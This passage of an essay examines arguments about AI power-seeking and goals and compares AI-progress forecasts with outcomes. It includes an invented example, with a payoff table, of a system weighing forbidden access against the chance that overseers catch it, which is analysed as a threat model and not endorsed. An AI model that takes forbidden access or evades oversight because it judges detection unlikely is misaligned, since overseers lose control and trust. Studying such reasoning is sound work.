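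A narrower version of the argument, that AI systems have no goals of their own, is easier to defend. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models are "non-agential" and have no "intrinsic motivations or objectives". Hochman, in *Artificial intelligence or artificial confidence?*, writes that AI systems "are not trying to take over the world", and blames any harm on how people teach them or on trusting them too much. The security incidents do not refute this argument, because the models were carrying out tasks that testers had given them, but a system can still do harm while pursuing someone else's goals.

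*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026), a review of 363 articles, criticises both AI alarmism and the "stochastic parrot" argument that language models merely recombine text without understanding it. Both alarm and dismissal can rest on an incomplete account of how AI works.

The alarming counterpart, that AI will seek power because developers train it to pursue goals, has a partly true premise but doesn't establish its conclusion. Reinforcement learning does reward models for completing tasks. Instrumental convergence seems to complete the argument, because money, access and freedom from being switched off would help with almost any goal. But a model that has learned to complete tasks in training may not pursue a lasting goal elsewhere. Even if it does, power being useful doesn't mean that seeking it is the best course, or that nothing else the model has learned would prevent it.

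The argument leaves a lot open, as an invented example shows. A system whose only goal is to finish a task succeeds 95% of the time with its permitted access. With forbidden access, it would succeed 99% of the time if nobody stopped it.

| Chance that overseers stop it | Success with forbidden access | Success with permitted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 × 0.99 = 89% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% | 95% |

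Taking the forbidden access is worthwhile for the system only when oversight is weak. It would be worthwhile more often if the system had an open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, because more access would keep adding to the result. It might never be worthwhile if training had also taught the system to stay within its permissions. Someone who worries about power-seeking can argue that future systems will have open-ended goals and that overseers will seldom catch them, but both claims need evidence, and "developers train it to pursue goals" supports neither.

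Both arguments start with something true about training and draw a conclusion about behaviour. Rozenblit and Keil noted that an explanation has no obvious end point, which may be why neither argument feels incomplete to the people who make it. A survey could test this by asking people to rate how sure they are of one of these conclusions before and after they write out the steps that lead to it.

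### Who forecast AI progress best

Some claims about AI have come due. Todd, who writes about AI and has taken part in a forecasting panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Almost everyone had expected slower progress:

| Forecast | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
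| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
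| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

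Knowledge of AI seems to have helped, since the experts did better than the public. General forecasting skill did not make up for a lack of that knowledge. But the experts' estimate for an unsolved maths problem was 28 years too late, so people who build AI can misjudge even what it will soon be able to do.

The company leaders' success is harder to interpret. They have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and people who always predict fast progress will look wise whenever progress is fast. The forecasts are also not independent, because many of them were wrong for the same reason, which was that progress unexpectedly continued at its faster pace after 2024.

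Most of these figures are single best guesses, so they don't show whether forecasters were overconfident. A forecaster who said 2054 but gave a wide range of dates was less overconfident than one who was sure of that date. Todd gave ranges for five formal forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell within those ranges, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to measure calibration.

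People who expected an immediate economic upheaval were also wrong. Todd and most other forecasters predicted no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none.

One disappointing or impressive result is a poor basis for a general view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who moved towards the guide's more sceptical position because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that position. A reader who became convinced of catastrophe after hearing about Navier–Stokes would be making a similar mistake.

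Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, which give little direct evidence about harm. Someone could have predicted every mathematical result of 2026 and still be wrong about extinction. The scores do weaken one reason for dismissing the risk. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and those who believed this because they expected slow progress now have less reason to. In the same survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and progress in mathematics does not show whether they are right.
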